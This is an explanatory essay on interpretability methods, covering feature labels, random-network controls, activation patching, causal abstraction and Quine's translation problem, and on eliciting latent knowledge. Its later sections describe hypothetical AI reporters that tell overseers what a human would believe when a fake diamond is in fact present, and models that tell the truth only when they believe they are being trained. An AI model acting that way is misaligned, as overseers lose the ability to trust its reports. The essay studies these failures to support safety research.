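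Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons in BERT by showing people either a neuron's ten top sentences from one collection or random sentences, without saying which. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of the neurons and for 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Across four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each. The researchers think this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a different group of sentences is at the far end each time.

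Some directions did behave consistently. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer among the Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rose. A label is therefore more convincing if it predicts the feature's weak and moderate activations as well as its strongest ones, in several kinds of text.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

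*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing, and finds that some activations correlate with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove this result, but other false findings are strong enough to survive it. The paper therefore recommends also running the whole analysis on randomized networks. If a real network scores higher than 20 randomized ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

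To test feature labels, Heap and colleagues replaced all the weights in language models from the Pythia family with random numbers of about the same size, then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the labels scored about as well in fuzzing as labels for the trained model. In another control, they gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

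This control helps explain the result. A random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a feature for "small" or "tasks". The label "the word *tasks*" would then be correct, even though it reveals nothing that the network learned. This differs from the case of the invented Indus-style emblems, where every reading of the signs as sounds was false.

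Heap and colleagues object to the average score because it hides differences between the features that sparse autoencoders find in trained and random networks. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these had accurate labels too. The random networks mostly had features for one or a few words. Labels had also separated trained from random networks in an earlier study of very small models, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap for their smaller models.

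As a different control, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. In one version, the directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. Its labels scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder, and it explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%.

This version was only partly random, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so a turn of 37 degrees allows a lot of learning. When the directions could not move at all, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variation. The experiment is better evidence that the usual scores are lenient than that training adds nothing. Korznikov and colleagues also describe it as a criticism of the scores rather than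 of sparse autoencoders.

Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, which provided the ground truth that real models lack. When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features (one type found only 3). The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of active features for each activation, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, that type recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones, although a safety researcher might be looking for a rare one.

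### Two runs, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one run with the closest feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that rebuilds it.

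For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. For a small Pythia model, 42% were shared, and even with nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Overlap increased with longer training but was lower for larger autoencoders. Earlier studies of small autoencoders had found more than 90% of features in both runs. Autoencoders that used the activity penalty in the formula above were more stable than those that kept a fixed number of features. However, the fixed-number type did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features, so more stable autoencoders may not be more accurate.

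A feature with an accurate label could still be missing from another run. One feature's label, "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.87, but its closest match in the other run had a vague label about characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56.

Two different lists of a model's features can both be right, since one may have a single feature for sharks where the other has separate ones for great whites and hammerheads. This was not true of the keys for the Indus-style emblems, which gave the same sign different sounds, so at most one could be right. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. This especially weakens conclusions based on not finding a feature. If an auditor finds no feature for deception, a second run might still produce one.

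*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Comparison with random networks does not solve it. The paper's answer to the claim that researchers just need better methods is that many of the improvements so far have been statistical controls, added one at a time. It also allows researchers doing exploratory work to use a doubtful label to decide what to investigate next, as long as they do not report it as a finding.

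### Changing the feature

A feature can predict where sharks are mentioned even if the model never uses that feature. Wenner similarly raised the possibility that bees don't use the information in the dance, and Gould answered him by making bees misread it. AI researchers can intervene more directly by overwriting part of an activation.

The usual method is activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks.

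To test a single feature, she replaces only the part of the activation that lies along the feature's direction, v:

new activation = h_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Here h_B is the activation for the Colosseum sentence, and p_A and p_B are the two sentences' scores along v, which has length 1. In steering, she chooses how much of v to add rather than taking the amount from another sentence. If the label "sharks" is right, adding v should make the model write more about sharks, and subtracting v should make it write less about them.

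A good test also checks that nothing else changes. Korznikov and colleagues took feature values from the word "Tokyo" and inserted them at the word "Paris". The edit succeeded if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language Parisians speak.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested early labels that Bills and colleagues had produced for neurons with GPT-4. Even the labels given the highest confidence often failed to predict when a neuron was active, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model used the concept named in the label. But the lack of an effect does not prove a label wrong, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a change.

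An edit can also succeed too easily. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the Paris edits with autoencoders whose directions were random. These scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. A version whose directions could move slightly did at least as well as the ordinary ones. The test involves learning which of the tens of thousands of features to swap. With so many to choose from, a combination of random directions can probably produce much of the effect, so a successful edit is weak evidence that each feature in it has the right label.

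### The right answer by the wrong route

Makelov and colleagues found that an intervention can succeed by using a part of the network that normally does nothing. Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply copies its input, x, to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3) = x

Unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 also contains the number but is not connected to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but dormant, since it is always zero.

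Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the difference in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, which plays no part when the network runs normally. Yet the researcher would see the same output if the direction did carry the number.

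Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2. They used unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to a store, and John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". An earlier study had worked out much of how GPT-2 does this, including where it passes on information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues used a program to search for a direction that would shift the model towards the wrong name, first in one layer of hidden units that seemed to contribute little to the task, and separately in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. They then removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from the output, as unit 1 is in the small example, and patched again.

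| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the hidden units in the layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in those units | 47% | 4% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

At 100%, the model has no preference between the names on average. The direction in the hidden units had a considerable effect, although patching the entire layer had almost none. Most of that direction's effect depended on the disconnected part, whereas the effect of the residual stream direction hardly did.

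In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which some of them had developed. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They also apply the test to unit 3 of the small example, the unit everyone agrees carries the number. Removing its disconnected part reduces the output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the right answer too. They point out that in GPT-2 the suspicious direction changed only 4% of answers, whereas their own studies often reach about 85%, so they would have concluded that the search had found nothing.

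Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify an illusion by itself. But Makelov and colleagues have a point about small effects, because a network may spread one signal over several components, none of which can change the answer alone. Their best evidence in GPT-2 comes from comparing patching one direction with patching the whole layer. If patching the whole layer does nothing, a direction inside it that changes the output when patched probably doesn't affect the output during normal use.

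### Mappings that can fit anything

To translate a whole calculation instead of one feature, researchers can propose a simple algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. This approach is called causal abstraction. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm might record whether the first or second name is repeated, then choose the other name. The researcher changes that record to its value for another sentence, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network then give the same answer. The share of matching answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

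To make the change in the network, she needs a mapping that shows where the activations store the record. Most researchers use linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested more flexible mappings. These reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear mappings, accuracy came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

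The team also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can fit any algorithm to any network that gives the right answers. Two of the assumptions are that the activations preserve all the information in the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. The mapping can then recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and set the activations to produce the required answer, much as Clever Hans's questioners did the arithmetic for him.

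The proof guarantees only that such a mapping exists, not that a program could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring accuracy on sentences they had kept out of training.

Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem, but it might miss information that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small networks trained to repeat sequences store information this way, but that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that did so for a variable it used in a calculation. Linear mappings therefore seem a reasonable default. Someone who uses a more flexible mapping should at least try it on a random network and on a wrong algorithm first.

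### What the intervention leaves unnamed

An AI researcher can repeat exactly the same intervention on thousands of sentences, so she can measure a feature's effect precisely and compare it with the effects of equally large changes in random directions.

The result of an intervention is evidence about what the feature does, but several labels may fit it. If adding a direction makes the model write about sharks, the label could be "sharks", "dangerous fish" or "change the subject to sharks", just as more than one English sentence fits the bee dance. More interventions can help narrow the choice. For example, the researcher could add the direction while the model writes a story set in a river and see whether piranhas appear, which would favor "dangerous fish".

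Other pairs of labels imply the same results for every experiment. For example, a feature might be active after the words "not only" and make "but also" more likely. A researcher who studied the texts that trigger it might call it "the phrase *not only*", while one who studied its effects might call it "*but also* is coming". Both labels imply the same activations and the same results from every patch.

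## Whether there is one right translation

Two labels for a feature, such as "the phrase *not only*" and "*but also* is coming", can imply the same result in every experiment. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that when two translations fit all possible evidence, there is no fact about which one is right, not even one we are unable to discover.

### A rabbit runs past

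Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Look, a rabbit" and tests her guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to a rabbit of another color and no to an owl.

A linguist's guess that "gavagai" means "Look, a rabbit" fits what she observes, but so would "Look, an undetached part of a rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. She could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to rule out parts, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case someone talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of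 Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of test, while Christopher Hookway thought a translator could always save the odd reading by changing another part of the translation.

The Linear B tripod tablet has the number 2 beside the word for a pair of tripods. Two tripods have six legs, so the word can hardly mean "tripod part" unless the number sign means something like "belonging to two different objects". A reader could make that change, but she would then have to read every number on every tablet the same way.

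Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, gave a neater example. Suppose "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of any area 100 miles south of an Italian city. Then "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. If we shift all the other words to match, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false, although the words refer to different things.

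Quine's stronger thesis concerns whole sentences. Scientists can sometimes fit different theories to the same observations by changing their other assumptions. Quine argued that a translator could likewise attribute either of two theories to the speakers, provided that both made the same observable predictions. This would produce two translation manuals, each a complete set of rules for turning one language into the other. Both would fit everything the speakers ever said or did, but one could translate a sentence as something true and the other could translate it as something false. Quine gave a general argument for this but no worked example like the rabbit, so it is hard to judge how different two such manuals could be.

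### An unknown answer or no answer

If the Phaistos Disc carries a text, its maker presumably meant something by it. We don't know what, but a second disc might help us find out. By contrast, no further measurement could decide whether the air is really 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, because both figures describe the same temperature. Davidson compared rival interpretations to these scales. He thought there were facts about meaning that we could describe in more than one way. Quine concluded that there was no fact about which translation was correct.

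Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem, because even after we settle on a complete theory of the physical world, we could still choose either translation manual, and no fact would make the choice right or wrong. His reply assumes that the physical facts determine all the others, and that only observable behavior matters for meaning. Someone who thinks that events in the speaker's brain also matter can reject the second assumption. Another objection is that Quine's reasoning applies to our own words too, so there would be no fact about what you mean by "rabbit".

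A translator who swaps "left" and "right" throughout is wrong, and anyone fluent in both languages could correct her. But if Quine is right, even a fluent speaker could not settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts. Goldwasser and colleagues measure a translator's error against a single hypothetical bilingual. A second, equally fluent bilingual might translate differently, and the error would then depend on which one we asked.

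### Reasons to prefer "rabbit"

Linguists learn unknown languages without an interpreter by pointing, acting things out and letting speakers correct them. Quine accepted that translation works in practice. He thought the linguist should choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier, and denied only that this made it the one correct translation. Successful fieldwork is therefore consistent with his view, though it suggests that the alternative translations make little difference to people who want to trade or ask for directions.

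Davidson addressed this problem in 1973, calling it "radical interpretation". He pointed out that an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". She may use "blue" to mean green, or she may mean blue and be mistaken about emeralds. The interpreter can't tell which without assuming something about her beliefs. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should make the speaker's words and actions as intelligible as possible, which usually means treating most of what she says as true. Sometimes it is more charitable to assume a mistake, as Chadwick did when he attributed the number 1 beside a word for two vessels to a scribe's error.

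Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, emphasizes that for Davidson the principle of charity is necessary, because an interpreter who assumed nothing about a speaker's beliefs could never begin. But Rawling notes that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, would satisfy the principle and account for the speaker's behavior.

David Lewis wanted tighter limits. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. He then proposed six conditions for working out what Karl believes, wants and means:

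- **Charity:** Karl mostly believes and wants what he ought to, given his circumstances.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** He asserts only what he thinks is very probably true.
- **Generativity:** The meanings of his sentences follow from a limited set of reasonably simple rules.
- **Manifestation:** His beliefs normally show in his behavior, including his speech.
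- **Triangle:** What he means stays the same whichever language we use to describe it.

Lewis accepted that his six conditions for interpreting a speaker, Karl, might not decide whether a word refers to rabbits or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits. But he did not believe that two interpretations could meet all six perfectly and still give Karl radically different beliefs. If someone found such a pair, he would conclude that he had left out a condition, which makes his position difficult to refute.

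Lewis later added that words tend to refer to natural categories. Philosophers use the invented word "grue" for things that are green until some future date and blue afterward. Until that date, a speaker whose word means "grue" uses it exactly as we use "green". Lewis would still translate it as "green", because green things resemble one another in a way grue things do not. This rule is reasonable for rabbits and colors but less helpful for a neural network, where a quantity that is simple for the network to calculate may seem as contrived to us as "grue".

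No one has had complete physical information about a person, but AI researchers come close to having it for a neural network. They still need something like Lewis's conditions to infer beliefs from that information, and some of the conditions may not hold. For example, a language model writing a villain's lines outputs many claims that would contradict its output in another conversation.

### How charity turns into projection

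The principle of charity favors translations that make the speaker sound like the translator. If whales often discuss something that people never think about, a charitable translator may reject the correct translation as absurd and choose a wrong one about food or family. A prior learned from human writing can have the same effect.

Lewis's version reduces the danger because the interpreter works out what Karl should believe given his own life, rather than assuming he believes what we do. For a sperm whale, that means a life of deep dives and hunting by sonar. But a biologist knows only some of what matters to a whale, and she will probably fill in the rest from human experience.

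A researcher could test whether a translation's subject comes from the whales' calls or from the prior by translating the same recordings with several different priors. One could favor talk about family, another navigation, and a third food. If each prior produces a fluent conversation about the subject it favors, the subject came from the prior. If all three produce warnings at the same points in the recordings, the warnings are more likely to come from the calls, though the priors could still all reflect a human tendency to expect warnings.

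### When English has no word for it

Whether a word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts" rarely matters in translating an ancient inventory, where the main difficulty is not knowing what the signs meant. Some words, such as the title of an office that no longer exists, may still lack an English equivalent.

Some animal signals may have no single right translation. "There is food over there" and "fly over there" both fit the honeybee's dance. In English we have to choose between a statement and a command, but bees may not have that distinction. If so, we could not find out which sentence is right by doing more experiments, because the dance doesn't correspond exactly to either. The same could be true of a feature in a network that responds to one phrase and promotes another.

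A partial translation gives as much of the meaning as English can express. "Something about echolocation" is a very rough one, and a better one might be possible. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that some people blind from birth understand verbs about seeing as accurately as sighted people do. People can evidently learn a lot about the words for a sense they lack, at least when they share a language with those who have it.

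A functional description records when a signal occurs and what follows. For one feature, "active after *not only*, and makes *but also* more likely" is more accurate than a one-word label. Researchers can test every part of this description without deciding what the feature means. But such descriptions can become very long, and readers may not be able to tell which details matter.

The translator can also leave a word or passage untranslated. Talbot did this in 1857 when he kept the Assyrian word *amsi*, so his readers could see that he didn't know what it meant. A translator should make clear whether she doesn't know the meaning or knows it but can't express it in English. She should also report how many passages she has left untranslated, because someone who leaves out everything difficult will seem more accurate than she is.

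Developers could also let verbalizers answer "no good English description", but they would need a way to test whether that answer was justified. For example, they could check whether several separately trained verbalizers all failed to produce a description that predicted the activation's effects.

### The diamond in the vault

Some questions about AI models can be expressed well in English and have clear answers, but the translation may still be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described such a case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to make powerful AI systems safe.

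In their example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating a complicated vault. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then approve plans whose predicted video ends with the diamond in place. But a plan may be too complicated for them to follow, and it might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake that looks the same in the predicted video. Something in the predictor's calculations must reflect the swap, or it could not have predicted the video correctly.

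Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in English. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. It could learn to be a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has worked out into English. It could also become a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. These are their answers to "Is the diamond still there?":

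| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training questions include only cases like the first two, because people would answer the last one wrong. Both reporters therefore get the same score. If people also make predictable mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them.

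The human simulator takes charity to an extreme by attributing to the predictor whatever a human would believe. Unlike "rabbit part", its answer is wrong, because the diamond is gone. The predictor "knows" this in the sense that part of its calculation tracks the theft and makes its predictions more accurate. Christiano and colleagues limited the problem to clear questions like this so that nobody could excuse a failure as a matter of interpretation.

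### Remedies and counterexamples

They looked for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposed a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" described a case where it could fail. The first proposals were for better training answers. In one, a person operates the vault herself, tries to fool other people, and then gives the correct answers. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that people could discover, and she exploits flaw 9 while someone watching checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the watcher would now get the answer wrong. But a reporter could pass by imitating an extremely thorough person who checks all 100, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

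The builder could reply that AI assistants should teach people the physics. This might not be enough, because training a network to predict something can be much easier than explaining it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why. So the predictor could still use facts that people and their assistants had not discovered.

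Another proposal was for people to adopt whichever model of the world makes the best predictions. But that model might not contain a diamond. A person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the predictor might record what is at each point in space. A translator could then search the points for a diamond. A stranger model might have nothing that corresponds so neatly to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that make up the world in a given model. This is the reverse of the problem with the whales' sonar, because the predictor may lack a concept that English has a word for.

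They also considered penalizing reporters for how they worked out their answers:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favor the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator needs a whole model of human beliefs | If the predictor is large enough, translating its concepts is even more complicated |
| Long calculations | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may take less work than searching a huge predictor |
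| Waiting for the predictor's final steps | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the whole video | Once a thief has rigged the camera, it is already clear that people will see nothing wrong |
| Working with many different predictors | A simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator can memorize one predictor and answer nonsense for all others |
| Inconsistent answers | A simulator may report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one | It can learn to give whatever answers pass the consistency checks |

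These counterexamples show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that worked even in the worst case, because they feared that a method that worked on current models might suddenly fail on more capable ones. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that such a method was possible.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. For a question about some fact Y, they compare two answers:

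honest answer = the y with the largest P_model( Y = y | what the model observes )

simulated answer = the y with the largest P( Y = y | what the evaluator observes )

P_model stands for the probabilities the model assigns. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs perfectly will be a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either a simulator or an honest model. Feedback based only on the answers cannot guarantee an honest model.

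The theorem does not establish how likely a simulator is, and it does not cover methods that use evidence from inside the model to prefer one reporter over another. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the model's world. A question about such a variable might have no right answer to elicit, as with Quine's rabbit.

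*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm for drawing out a model's knowledge without relying on human answers. It searches for true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. One test was to guess a blogger's gender from their posts. Language models do this far better than people, but prompting them with people's guesses failed to bring out their full ability. In another test, the "better" of two poems was secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than chance, because it can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

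Unsupervised elicitation methods may pick out a concept that is more prominent than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested these methods, along with methods that train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will answer hard ones well. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the model had to choose between two solutions to a math problem. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with a randomly chosen one of the two solutions.

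The methods' confidence was also about as high for political value judgments as for math, so it was no guide to which questions had a factual answer. Combining several methods helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody would have the correct answers to check against.

Two other approaches change the situation in which the model answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model an "honest persona" that writes a review and a pass/fail verdict. Most of the measurements come from one test model made by Anthropic, and the persona sometimes wrote an accurate review but gave the wrong verdict. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that it will learn how to answer an ideal evaluator. This requires the model to generalize correctly to an evaluator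 better than any in its training, and feedback on its answers cannot guarantee that it will.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself moved toward an approach that might not require a translation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the task of distinguishing a safe diamond from a rigged camera. The idea is to work out why the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and to raise an alarm when it makes that prediction for a different reason. This functional check could work even if nobody had a word for the difference.

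It does require a good explanation of the predictor's calculations. *returning to arc*, a 2026 post by ARC's returning executive director, describes a plan to find such explanations automatically and use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations. An explanation might reveal, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The post gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.
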